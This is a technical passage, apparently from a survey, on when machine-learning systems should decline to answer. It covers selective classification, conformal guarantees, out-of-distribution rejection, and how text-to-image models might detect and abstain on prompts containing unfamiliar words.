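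On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network had an error rate of 6.79% when it answered everything. At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network with a threshold on its top probability. At 95% coverage, the rates were 4.16% and 4.55%. The gains are small, and the designer has to train a new network for each level of coverage.

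Without further adjustment, a SelectiveNet trained to answer 75% of images answered 80% of the test images. The ordinary network missed the target by more, answering only 64% when Geifman and El-Yaniv set its threshold on the training images. They corrected both by setting the threshold on held-out images, which didn't need labels because coverage depends only on how many images the system answers.

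According to *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024), Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that networks trained with a selection output select better using their top class probability than using that output. If so, joint training helped mainly by producing a better classifier, and the designer could keep that classifier and discard the selection output.

### Why most classifiers fall short of the best curve

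*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies the gap between a real risk-coverage curve and the best possible one, shown as the difference between the last two columns in the ten-image table. If a classifier is right on a share a of all inputs, a perfect ranking would give it no errors up to coverage a, and an accuracy of a/c at any higher coverage c. The paper proves that the gap is at most the sum of several terms. The only term beyond the designer's control comes from inputs whose labels are inherently uncertain. The others come from a model too simple for the task, ranking errors, small samples, imperfect training and changes in the inputs.

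Their result about calibration matters most for choosing a score. Designers often calibrate a network by correcting its confidence so that answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Like a change of threshold, a correction that keeps the inputs in the same order can't repair a bad ranking, so it would leave every selective risk in the ten-image table unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by one constant, made its confidence much more accurate but hardly changed the gap, because it can reorder inputs only slightly. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, since it changed the ranking of the images.

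They also describe a check for ranking errors. A developer trains a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can still be improved.

The gap grew when the test images differed from the training images. Rabanser and Papernot blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs to increasing degrees, and in another test, they used cancer scans from a different hospital. As the corruption increased, declining the least confident cases removed fewer of the errors, because the networks were now often wrong with high confidence. The paper leaves open-ended text generation and the rejection of inputs from outside the training distribution to future work.

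### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that turn any score into a statement with a guaranteed probability. In its basic form, the output is a set of possible answers. Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, summarise the procedure. For every calibration example, the designer computes a score that is high when the true answer fits the model's prediction badly, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. With n examples and a tolerated failure rate α, the threshold τ is the score in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is at most τ. Then

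P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is a counting argument. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, τ is the 90th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90.

This argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change any probabilities. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a calibration set of English prompts and a new prompt in Finnish would not be. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so a system can satisfy it while failing much more often for some users than for others.

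A designer can add a second threshold, above which the system abstains instead of returning a set of answers. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, for language models and for models that also take images as input. Their system gives one answer when its uncertainty is low, a set when it is moderate and nothing when it is high. A learning algorithm adjusts the two thresholds. They measured AUROC, the chance that the system's confidence ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. On five multiple-choice benchmarks with images, the open model LLaVA-v1.6-34B averaged 0.80, against 0.74 for the better of two standard conformal methods. The smaller language model Qwen-7B averaged only 0.60 on five text benchmarks.

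Tayebati and colleagues also report that the system met a 90% "coverage" target. In conformal prediction, coverage usually means the probability that the output contains the right answer, not the share of inputs answered. Their version also gives credit when the system avoids a wrong guess by declining. As they describe the procedure, the algorithm tunes the thresholds on results from the test questions, so the figures may be too favourable, and the standard guarantee no longer follows without further argument.

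### Abstention in open-ended generation

A conformal method can score every possible answer to a multiple-choice question, but nobody can list every possible essay or program. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore score only the answer the model gives. One such score is perplexity, which is high when the model assigned low probabilities to its own words. The system answers if the score is at most τ, which is chosen by the same counting rule as before. The probability that it answers a new question is then between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

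This fixes how often the system answers but not how often it is right, and even a random score would satisfy it. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second bound:

P(right | answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) · r/n

Here r is the number of calibration questions the model got right, and 1 − β is the share of right answers the system is guaranteed to keep. Suppose the model is right on half of the questions, and the system answers 40% of them and keeps 70% of the right answers. With a large calibration set, at least about 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 87.5% of the system's answers are right. A score that separated right from wrong answers less well would keep fewer of the right ones, which would lower the bound.

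The second bound is less reliable than the first because it treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions, r/n, as its true accuracy. With 1,000 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, r/n will often be off by one or two percentage points, and the bound doesn't account for this error.

To get a better score than perplexity, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the layers that store most of a model's factual knowledge changed its internal representation of the question, and whether the result resembled the pattern for questions the model had answered correctly. A small program trained on labelled answers combined these measurements with the model's own confidence. They tested the method on six sets of questions with open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. When the system answered rather than abstained, it was right 75.0% of the time on average,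 the best of the methods compared.

With Gemma-3-4B, the new score had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.86 on the six datasets, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for perplexity. The two were almost equal on common-sense questions, at 0.72 and 0.71. The comparison favours the new score because the other scores were not trained on labelled answers. The methods' accuracy converged as the system answered more questions, since a system that answers nearly everything is about as accurate as its underlying model.

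A method can also return several samples and guarantee that at least one is acceptable. Shahrokhi and colleagues point out that a fixed number of samples restricts what can be guaranteed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the older model GPT-4o-mini produced a correct solution within 25 attempts for about 85% of the problems. A method restricted to those 25 attempts therefore can't promise a failure rate below about 15% unless it declines some problems.

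Their own method estimates from the problem alone how many samples it will take. If each sample is acceptable with probability p, then at least one of K samples is acceptable with probability 1 − α or more when

K ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

With α = 0.1, a prompt with p = 0.2 needs 11 samples, while one with p = 0.05 needs 45. The method estimates p, corrects the number of samples K using calibration data, and declines if the corrected number exceeds the budget. It can therefore decline only the hard prompts, before generating anything. An earlier method for language models either found valid settings for all prompts or declined them all, and on MATH it declined them all at tolerated failure rates below 20%.

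### Inputs unlike anything in training

The guarantees in the earlier sections can fail if the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a system's threshold lets it answer 80% of familiar inputs, and 2% of those answers are wrong. It also answers half of the unfamiliar inputs, and all of those answers are wrong. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the selective risk (the error rate among answers given) is 2.6%. If 10% are unfamiliar, it is 8.4%, even though the designer calibrated the threshold correctly.

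Unfamiliar inputs call for novelty rejection instead of ambiguity rejection. It is also known as *distance rejection*, because it declines inputs that lie far from the training data. A threshold on the top probability can fail at this, partly because of the way networks compute class probabilities. A network first gives each class a raw score z, then applies the *softmax* function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

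Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 9, 3 and 2 for cat, dog and horse give a 99.7% probability of cat. Scores of 1, −5 and −6 give the same probability, though every score is much lower. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) proposes using margins between raw scores because softmax probabilities also change with the scale of the scores. Margins address that problem but can't distinguish these two examples, since the margin between cat and dog is 6 in both.

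Accurate probabilities wouldn't solve the problem either if they cover only the known classes. Suppose a classifier knows only cats and dogs, and a photo has a 0.04 probability of being a cat, 0.01 of being a dog and 0.95 of being some other animal. Given that the animal is a cat or a dog, the probability that it is a cat is 0.04/0.05, or 80%. Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.3 for declining would therefore answer "cat" and be wrong on 96% of such photos. Yet it would decline a photo that was certainly a cat or a dog, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that for some problems no threshold on the top probability gives the best decisions. Such a threshold is still a fairly good baseline in practice, because many networks are less confident on unfamiliar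 images.

They also derived the best rule for a system that meets both kinds of input. Let p_in(x) be the density of familiar inputs at x, which is high where they are common, and p_out(x) the density of unfamiliar ones. Let m(x) be the top probability among the known classes. Declining a familiar input costs c_in, answering an unfamiliar one costs c_out, and misclassifying a familiar one costs 1 − c_in − c_out. These weights also absorb how common unfamiliar inputs are. At x, answering contributes (1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − m(x)) · p_in(x) + c_out · p_out(x) to the expected cost, and declining contributes c_in · p_in(x). Dividing both by p_in(x) shows that the system should decline when

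(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − m(x)) + c_out · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

The first term is Chow's expected loss with a weight, and the second adds a penalty for novelty. With c_in and c_out both set to 0.2, the rule gives these decisions:

| Input | Top probability | p_out/p_in | Left side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Answer |
| Between two known classes | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.29 | Decline |
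| Unlike the training data | 0.95 | 4 | 0.83 | Decline |
| Somewhat unclear and somewhat unusual | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.23 | Decline |

Neither term alone exceeds 0.2 for the last input, but their sum does. If c_out is 0, the novelty term disappears and Chow's rule remains. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, the decision depends only on the density ratio.

However, designers rarely know p_out, because they can't foresee every unfamiliar input users will send. Narasimhan and colleagues tried two substitutes. The simpler one combines an existing confidence score with an existing novelty score, as *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) had already done with a different formula. The other learns the density ratio from unlabelled inputs that the system receives in use, some familiar and some not.

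They tested the simpler version with ImageNet as the familiar data and eight other image collections as the unfamiliar data. They measured the area under a risk-coverage curve that counts both kinds of mistake (lower is better). With the better of two novelty scores, the combined rule beat all the other methods on five collections. On photographs of celebrities, it scored 0.145, compared with 0.241 for the top probability alone. But it did worse than the top probability on ImageNet-O, 0.378 against 0.325. Researchers had picked the images in that collection because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. The optimal rule assumes the true density ratio is known, and using a poor estimate can do more harm than leaving the ratio out.

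Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs didn't reliably help. In tests with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the version trained on unfamiliar images often did best when the test images came from the same collection as those images. When they came from a different collection, the simpler version, which had seen no unfamiliar images, was often better. On photographs of house numbers, for example, the simpler version scored 0.204 and the other 0.289, where lower is better.

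## What changes when the output is an image?

The rules for declining assume that an answer is either right or wrong, and that the system can estimate its chance of being right. A photograph of a dog has one correct label, but many different pictures would satisfy a request for a dog on a beach, and people would disagree about whether many others do.

An image generator has a probability for each picture, p(image | prompt), but it measures how often the model would draw that picture, not whether the picture is what the user wanted. A model that drew a bowl of noodles for *pagpag* on every seed would be completely consistent and always wrong. Diffusion models also don't report this probability in normal use.

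### Who decides that an image is wrong

So someone or something outside the model has to judge the pictures. Let A(x, y) be 1 if the judge accepts image y for prompt x, and 0 if not. The chance that the model's next image for x is acceptable is then

q(x) = average of A(x, y) over the images y that the model would draw for x

Chow's rule works again if the top probability is replaced with q(x), the share of seeds on which the model draws an acceptable picture. If the penalty is 0.3 for declining and 1 for an unacceptable picture, and q(x) is 0.6, the expected penalty for answering is 0.4 and the system should decline. But q(x) has to be estimated from judged examples, and its meaning depends on what the judge was asked. If the prompt is for a candlelit kitchen table with a plate of *pagpag* and the model draws some other food, a judge asked whether the picture broadly matches the prompt would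 probably accept it, but a judge asked whether it shows *pagpag* would not. The second question is the useful one for unfamiliar prompts.

The choice of judge can greatly change a guarantee. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this for systems that turn questions into database queries. The usual automatic judge counts a query as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one sample database, although two different queries can return the same table by chance. The researchers calibrated such a system to answer wrongly on at most 10% of all questions. Two human experts, who did not see the automatic verdicts, then found that it answered wrongly on 20.0% of questions with one model and 17.2% with another. A stricter judge that used several databases was also unreliable. The experts rejected 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers it accepted,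 and only 36.8% and 36.3% of those it rejected. The statistics were sound, but they guaranteed only agreement with the judge, which was often mistaken.

Liu and colleagues also found that confidence scores built from an automatic judge's results looked better when the same judge supplied the labels. This happened in all 16 combinations they tried. An image system that used CLIP both to score prompts and to judge pictures would risk similarly inflated results.

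A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) could judge far more pictures than people can. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) asked several such models to sort increasingly noisy photographs into ten categories. When the instructions allowed the answer "unknown", the models were much more accurate on the photographs they did classify. One model described noisy photographs differently on each run, but gave much the same description every time for a galaxy on which human annotators disagreed about spiral arms. Wang and Nalisnick attribute this consistency to a lack of specialist knowledge.

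An automated judge of images for unfamiliar prompts may not know the word either. Human raters can have the same problem, since someone who has never heard of *pagpag* can't tell whether a picture shows it. The labels for such prompts would have to come from people who know the word, or from a judge with a reliable reference picture.

### Where a "no" can come from

A gate checks the prompt before the image model starts, so declining takes almost no compute. A fixed gate always makes the same decision for the same prompt, but it can't detect when an odd word happens to produce a good picture.

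A monitor that reads signals from inside the network as the network removes noise could stop the generation halfway, but only someone who runs the model has access to those signals.

Checking the finished image gives a judge the most evidence, because it can compare the picture with the prompt. But every rejected picture still has to be generated. One high-quality square image from the older GPT Image 2 costs about 21 cents, and complex prompts can take up to two minutes, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*. Users can also resubmit a prompt and get a different image from a new seed, which gives a bad image another chance to pass. If the check mistakenly passes 10% of bad images, a user who submits the same prompt five times has a 41% chance of getting one, assuming that all five images are bad and the mistakes are independent.

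Finally, a language model can read the prompt before the image model does and reply in words. It can explain that it doesn't recognise a name, ask what the user meant or look the name up. But the two models may have different vocabularies. A language model may be able to define *pagpag* and so pass the request on to an image model that can't draw it.

### What current products do with unknown words

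In the same guide, which covers the GPT Image 2.5 models, OpenAI lists four limitations: slow responses, imperfect text inside pictures, recurring characters that change between pictures, and imprecise layout. It doesn't list unknown words. When OpenAI blocks a request, the guide explains, the software returns the code "moderation_blocked" with a category such as harassment or violence, and reports whether the block came from the input or the output. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* also describes checks on prompts and images as a protection against harmful outputs. So OpenAI already checks both prompts and finished images, but the documented purpose of both checks is to refuse content that violates its policies. For its newer models, OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* tells users to refine one thing at a time and inspect the result, so users must notice a wrong picture themselves.

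Developers can send a prompt directly to one of OpenAI's image models, or to a language model, such as GPT-6 Astra, that calls the image model as a tool. The language model can reply in text, and OpenAI's sample code allows for a response that contains no image. Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026) reported that ChatGPT Images 2.0 added web access and a "thinking" mode.

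Google comes closest to documenting an abstention. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation limitations*, which covers Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Gemini 3 Pro Image, the model might return only text if the prompt is ambiguous. Google suggests asking clearly for images, so the ambiguity seems to be about whether the user wants an image rather than what an unknown word means.

Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, a newer guide that covers the current Nano Banana 2.1, doesn't include that warning or mention unknown words in its limitations. The limitations list 15 languages for best performance, which don't include Finnish or Tagalog. By default the model returns both text and images, but a developer can request only images, which leaves no text output to explain a problem. Google also offers a search feature, and one of its example prompts tells the model to find accurate images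 of a resplendent quetzal before drawing the bird. Search could help with many unfamiliar prompts, though it doesn't support using web pictures of real people.

Midjourney's *Prompt Basics* says that even a single word or emoji works as a prompt, and that Midjourney's default style fills the gaps in a short one. It doesn't mention declining to generate an image, although Simonen and colleagues found that emojis often produced default images.

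Midjourney has since begun testing something closer to a check on the finished image. Its default model has been V8.2 since 24 July 2026, according to Blake Crosley's *AI Image Generation*, a personal site. In October, Midjourney's test site added a Thinking Mode, which Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* describes as rerunning V8.2 jobs with smarter prompt correction. According to Crosley, the mode first checks the image against the prompt. If so, Midjourney has most of what it needs to abstain, but it responds to a poor match by generating another image.

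None of the three companies documents that its product declines prompts containing words the image model hasn't learned. The products may still do so in practice, particularly where a language model handles the request. Sending them the 130 public prompts from the Midjourney study would show whether they do.

### How Conf-Gen works

Basic conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, but nobody can list all possible images. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, adapts the method to generated outputs with a three-part framework.

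The *selection function* C_λ(x, y) takes the input x and a sequence y of model outputs, and determines what the system returns. The number λ sets how strict the selection is. For an image service, a higher λ could mean skipping more doubtful pictures.

The *admissibility function* A scores how acceptable the returned output is. The score can be 1 or 0, or the share of human raters who approve. The system never needs to calculate it for a new prompt, so people can provide it instead of a program.

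The third part is a calibration set of n examples, each labelled by whether the system's output would be admissible at each setting of λ. If the system can only choose among a few generated images, raters need to judge each image just once to cover every setting.

Calibration averages the admissibility over the n examples at each λ and picks the smallest λ for which

average admissibility ≥ γ · (n + 1)/n

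where γ is the target. For a new input, the guarantee is then

expected admissibility ≥ γ

The factor (n + 1)/n allows for the new input scoring 0, the worst possible score. It makes the total over the n calibration examples at least (n + 1)γ, so the average over all n + 1 would still be at least γ. Under exchangeability, the new input has the same expected admissibility as any of the others at a threshold chosen from all n + 1 together. The system's threshold is at least as cautious as that one, which completes the proof as long as extra caution doesn't reduce admissibility. Earlier methods required this condition to hold for every example, but Conf-Gen requires it only in expectation, given the thresholds. This suits images better because a more cautious choice can sometimes produce a worse picture.

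The factor matters when there are few examples. For n = 26 and a target of 90%, the calibration examples must average 93.5%. A target above 26/27 (96.3%) can't be met even if every calibration image is perfect, and λ then goes to infinity.

The system needs something admissible to return at that extreme. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest adding an element, Abstain, to the possible outputs and defining any output that contains it as having admissibility of at least γ. They compare abstaining to returning a conformal set that contains every possible answer, which is certain to include the truth but is uninformative. Abstaining satisfies the guarantee by definition, even if the user would have preferred an image.

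### The experiment with memorised images

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues tested the framework on a different failure of image models. For certain prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates a near-copy of a picture from its training data, which could infringe copyright. They split 52 such memorised pictures evenly between calibration and testing.

The process for each picture began with the prompt that triggers the copy. A program found the word fragment that contributed most to memorisation, a language model changed it, and Stable Diffusion drew a new image. Repeating this gave a series of images that should drift away from the copy. The selection function returned the first image in the series whose score passed the threshold, or the last image if none did.

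The score was a weighted average, over all the denoising steps, of the squared size of the gap between the prompted and unprompted predictions in guidance. A large gap is a sign of memorisation. The score monitors the generation process, but it is complete only when the image is finished.

Ten people from a pool of 40 recruited online rated each image. They chose "bad" for a copy or near-copy, "good" for an image with similar content that wasn't a copy, and "medium" for one that was too different from the original or unrelated to it. An image's admissibility was the share of its raters who chose "good" or "medium". The paper reports that the guarantee held on the test images and that a large share of the ratings for the selected images were "good". But with 26 test images, one image that all ten raters call a copy lowers the average admissibility by nearly four percentage points.

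The "medium" label is the important detail for abstention. An unrelated image counted as admissible because it wasn't a copy, so a system that returned a woman with a bird on her head for every prompt would have satisfied the guarantee almost perfectly. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues reported the "medium" share separately to show that their system wasn't doing this. The score would not have prevented it, since it favours images that the prompt barely influenced, and a default image may be one of those. The selection rule also always returned an image, so the experiment tested how to choose an image but not when to withhold one.

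### A version for unfamiliar prompts

The same framework could govern a system that declines unfamiliar prompts. What follows is a construction with invented numbers, not an experiment.

The input x is a prompt, and y is the one image the model generates for it. Each prompt has an unfamiliarity score S. The selection function returns the image if S is below a threshold t and Abstain otherwise, so lowering t makes the system more cautious. Admissibility is 1 if the system abstains or if people who know the key word agree that the image depicts it. Otherwise it is 0, so a default image now counts as a failure.

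Suppose the designer draws 1,000 prompts at random from the service's traffic and the raters reject the images for 120 of them. For a target of 95%, the calibration average must reach 95.095%, so the system may return at most 49 bad images. The designer lowers t until the system withholds at least 71 of the 120. If it has to decline 300 prompts to withhold those 71, it also withholds 229 good images.

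The guarantee doesn't cover those 229, and it doesn't require a good score. With a random score, the system would have to decline about 592 of the 1,000 prompts before only 49 bad images remained. It would meet the 95% target, but 12% of the images it served would be bad, the same share as if it never declined.

### Success among all prompts and among served images

Those figures come from counting abstentions as successes. This kind of guarantee is *marginal*, meaning it averages over all prompts, answered or not. The database systems that Liu and colleagues studied have the same kind of guarantee, with abstentions counted as zero loss. A user who receives a picture cares instead about the selective risk, which is the share of all prompts that end in a bad image, divided by the coverage.

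Suppose a service advertises 98% success and counts each abstention as a success. Then up to 2% of all prompts may end in a bad image:

| Coverage | Bad images among those served, at most |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 2% | 100% |

At 10% coverage, the service answers 100 of every 1,000 prompts, and up to 20 of those images can be bad. In the last row, every image it serves can be bad. A marginal guarantee is therefore of little use unless the coverage is published with it.

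A possible remedy is to score an abstention as exactly γ instead of 1, which Conf-Gen's definitions allow. If φ is the coverage and s the success rate among served images, the average admissibility is then φ · s + (1 − φ) · γ. This reaches γ only if s does, so the marginal guarantee would become one about served images. In the example with 98% success and 10% coverage, the average would be 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 96.2%, below the 98% target. But the theorem requires that extra caution never lowers expected admissibility. Under this scoring, declining a prompt with a better than 98% chance of success would lower it, so the theorem would no longer apply.

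Geifman and El-Yaniv's method avoids the problem by directly bounding the error rate among answered inputs, but it needs more data. At 10% coverage, a service would have to screen about 3,420 prompts to collect the 342 failure-free answers that a 2% bound requires. Liu and colleagues mention that Richardson tried to certify selective risk for database queries and succeeded only at the loosest target.

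Liu and colleagues also cite a minimum abstention rate from work by Kotte. If a generator fails on a share μ of prompts and at most a share ρ of served images may be bad, the system must decline at least (μ − ρ)/(1 − ρ) of all prompts. With 12% failures and a 2% target, that is 10.2%. Reaching this minimum requires a score that flags only failures.

### New words and exchangeability

Each of these guarantees holds only if the calibration prompts resemble later ones. Unusual words don't by themselves violate this condition. Most of the names and things in the user requests that Wang, Feng and colleagues analysed appeared only once. If a service receives a steady stream of such names and calibrates on a random sample of it, the unusual names in later prompts will be comparable to those in the sample.

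Problems arise when the stream of prompts changes. A calibration set can't include the name of a game character or product created later, and that name may then appear in thousands of prompts within a day. A system that wrongly answers one of these prompts will probably answer the rest too. If 3% of a day's prompts contain the new name and all their images are wrong, those errors alone exceed a 2% allowance. Abstention also changes the stream, because people who get no picture will reword their prompts and try again.

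Even if the stream of prompts is stable, an average over all prompts can hide failures on a rare kind. If unfamiliar prompts make up 1% of traffic, a calibration set of 1,000 contains about ten of them. The system could fail on all ten and still meet a 98% target. If it answered all ten correctly, the true failure rate for such prompts could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 2% would take 149 unfamiliar prompts with no failures, which requires a calibration set of about 14,900 prompts.

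A designer could deliberately collect unfamiliar prompts and give them a separate guarantee. The system would then have to recognise which new prompts belong to that group, which is what the unfamiliarity score is already meant to do.

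## Which signals show that a prompt is unfamiliar?

A program can compute an unfamiliarity score from sources such as the words of the prompt, the calculations inside the network or the finished picture. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of how uncertain a text-to-image model is about its prompt. Earlier methods for diffusion models tested whether an existing picture was unlike the training data, so they needed adapting for cases where the user supplies only a prompt.

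### Ambiguity and missing knowledge

A prompt can fail for two reasons. If a user types "fis" instead of "fish", the model might draw a fish or a fist because the prompt is ambiguous. Franchi and colleagues call this *aleatoric uncertainty*. But if a model's training data included no pictures of Fumio Kishida, then prime minister of Japan, it can't draw him however clearly the user asks. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, or missing knowledge. Training on more data could remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

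A prompt is unfamiliar only if the model lacks the knowledge to draw what it describes; ambiguity alone doesn't make a prompt unfamiliar. This matters for abstention because the model should ask the user about an ambiguous prompt, but no answer from the user would teach it Kishida's face. A prompt can be both unfamiliar and ambiguous, such as the string *Shuttastfr*, which Midjourney presumably never learned and most people couldn't describe either.

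### How PUNC compares a caption with the prompt

Franchi and colleagues propose a method called PUNC. The image model generates a picture from the prompt, and a vision-language model writes a caption for the picture. A program then compares the caption with the prompt. The less they have in common, the higher the uncertainty.

The comparison uses two ratios:

recall = concepts in both texts / concepts in the prompt

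precision = concepts in both texts / concepts in the caption

Recall is the ratio to use for unfamiliar prompts, because when the model lacks knowledge, some of what the user asked for will be missing from the picture. A vague prompt lowers precision instead, because the model has to fill in details that nobody asked for.

A program can't count concepts directly, so PUNC counts words. One of its measures, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. For the prompt "a red fox on snow" and the caption "a fox standing on white snow", that series is "a fox on snow", so recall is 4/5 and precision is 4/6. Another measure, BERTScore, compares vectors from a language model instead of the words themselves, so "puppy" can partly match "dog".

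Caption recall should easily catch a default image when the prompt is one word. If the prompt is *pagpag* and the caption is "a painting of a woman with a cloud covering her face", recall is zero. However, recall would also be zero for a perfect picture of *pagpag* captioned "a plate of fried leftovers", so the check only works if the captioner has learned the word too.

Recall can also be high for a longer prompt even when the caption misses the unfamiliar word. Suppose the prompt is "a candlelit kitchen table with a plate of pagpag" and the caption is the same except that the last word is "noodles". Eight of the nine words match, so recall is 89% even though the dish is wrong. A system for detecting unfamiliar words would have to check each important word separately or give rare words more weight.

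In the paper's formula for PUNC, the vision-language model that writes the caption receives the original prompt along with the picture. It could then repeat words from the prompt that the picture doesn't show, which would make a wrong picture look right.

### The rival methods and the results

Franchi and colleagues compared PUNC with three methods that compare pictures with pictures:

- DDPM-OOD adds different amounts of noise to a generated picture, has the model remove the noise again, and measures how far the reconstructions differ from the original.
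- LMD masks parts of the picture instead and has the model fill them in.
- 2XDM generates two pictures from the same prompt and measures how much they differ.

In all three, a larger difference counts as a sign of uncertainty. The researchers measured differences either pixel by pixel or with LPIPS, which uses a trained network's features to approximate how different two images look to people. None of the three can distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge.

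For familiar prompts, the researchers used 20,000 detailed descriptions of ImageNet photographs written by GPT-4. For unfamiliar prompts, they had the vision-language model LLaVA-Next describe microscope images, satellite images and close-ups of textures, all of which they considered rare in the training data. They tested the image models Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, PixArt-Σ and the one-step model SDXS. The table gives the average AUROC in percent, which is the chance that an unfamiliar prompt outranks a familiar one. Guessing would give 50%.

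| Method | Microscopy | Remote sensing | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUNC, ROUGE-L recall | 90.75 | 89.04 | 57.01 |
| PUNC, BERTScore recall | 89.28 | 73.60 | 56.96 |
| DDPM-OOD, pixels | 66.29 | 73.07 | 72.64 |
| DDPM-OOD, LPIPS | 21.65 | 82.59 | 37.67 |
| LMD, pixels | 56.17 | 72.59 | 69.68 |
| LMD, LPIPS | 22.79 | 85.39 | 41.93 |
| 2XDM, pixels | 46.58 | 38.64 | 52.37 |
| 2XDM, LPIPS | 23.90 | 40.63 | 32.11 |

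The averages for DDPM-OOD and LMD leave out SDXS, because both methods need a model that works in several steps.

PUNC is clearly the best on microscopy and remote sensing. On textures, DDPM-OOD with a pixel comparison beats it by more than 15 points. PUNC averaged 57.01% on textures, scoring 84.10% with PixArt-Σ but only 45.64% to 50.71% with the other three models, which is no better than guessing. Franchi and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen textures in training after all.

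That explanation points to a weakness in the whole test, which counted every prompt about a texture as unfamiliar, whether or not the model drew it well. The AUROC therefore measures how well a score separates two collections of prompts, but a system that abstains needs a score that separates bad pictures from good ones.

The two collections also had different writers, GPT-4 for the familiar images and LLaVA-Next for the unfamiliar ones, so the prompts may differ in length and style as well as in subject. Length and style both affect a measure that counts matching words, and the effect can be large. Another of the paper's tests compared detailed prompts with vague ones of the form "An image of" plus the name of an ImageNet class. Precision under ROUGE-L separated the two with an AUROC of 100%, compared with 58.96% under BERTScore. A prompt of four or five words can match only a small part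 of a long caption, so ROUGE-L precision would be low even if the picture were perfect. Differences in length and style may also account for some of PUNC's 90.75% on microscopy. A fairer test would use familiar and unfamiliar prompts of the same length from the same writer.

### Why agreement between pictures misleads

2XDM compares two pictures generated from the same prompt and treats a larger than usual difference as a sign that the prompt is unfamiliar. The idea comes from language models, where an answer to a factual question is more likely to be right if the model gives it every time, and the model is probably guessing if its answers differ. In the table, however, 2XDM scores below 50% on both microscopy and remote sensing, so the unfamiliar prompts tended to give the more similar pictures.

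The reversal was extreme for SDXL on satellite prompts, where the pixel comparison had an AUROC of 9.28%. Treating similarity instead of difference as the warning sign would have raised this to about 91%. But the same model and comparison gave 65.66% on microscopy prompts, where reversing the score would have made it worse than guessing. A designer would need to know in advance which kind of unfamiliar prompt was coming to decide whether to reverse the score.

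One possible cause is that the model returns much the same picture when it doesn't recognise the prompt, as with default images. The subject matter could also have this effect. Satellite views and microscope slides are often fairly uniform, so any two may be close in pixels, while two good photographs of a fish can differ in background, angle and colour. Franchi and colleagues didn't test which explanation is right.

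Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, found evidence that pixel comparisons do react to such superficial features. Most of the pictures that an earlier method, BayesDiff, rated most uncertain had cluttered backgrounds, and most of those it rated most certain had clear ones. When Jazbec and colleagues computed their own score from pixels, it had the same fault.

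Comparing what the pictures show instead of their pixels would remove that fault, but agreement would still be a poor guide to whether a picture is right. Simonen and colleagues saw default images change with the seed. In Fraser's tests, a typical nonsense string produced no motif of its own, while "snudgeoid" produced 16 robots. Agreement between seeds can therefore be high, low or in between for words the model has never learned. It can also be low for a familiar prompt such as "a dog on a beach". A default image is one that *different* prompts share, and two samples from one prompt can't reveal that.

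### Changing the model while keeping the noise

Another way to look for missing knowledge is to keep the starting noise fixed and change the model slightly. The images should stay similar if the training data strongly support a certain picture, but may differ if the data only weakly constrain what the prompt should look like.

Jazbec and colleagues do this without training new models. They estimate how much the last layer's weights could change and still fit the training data about as well, then draw five sets of weights from that range. Each set generates a picture from the same noise. CLIP turns the pictures into vectors, and the more the vectors spread out, the higher the uncertainty.

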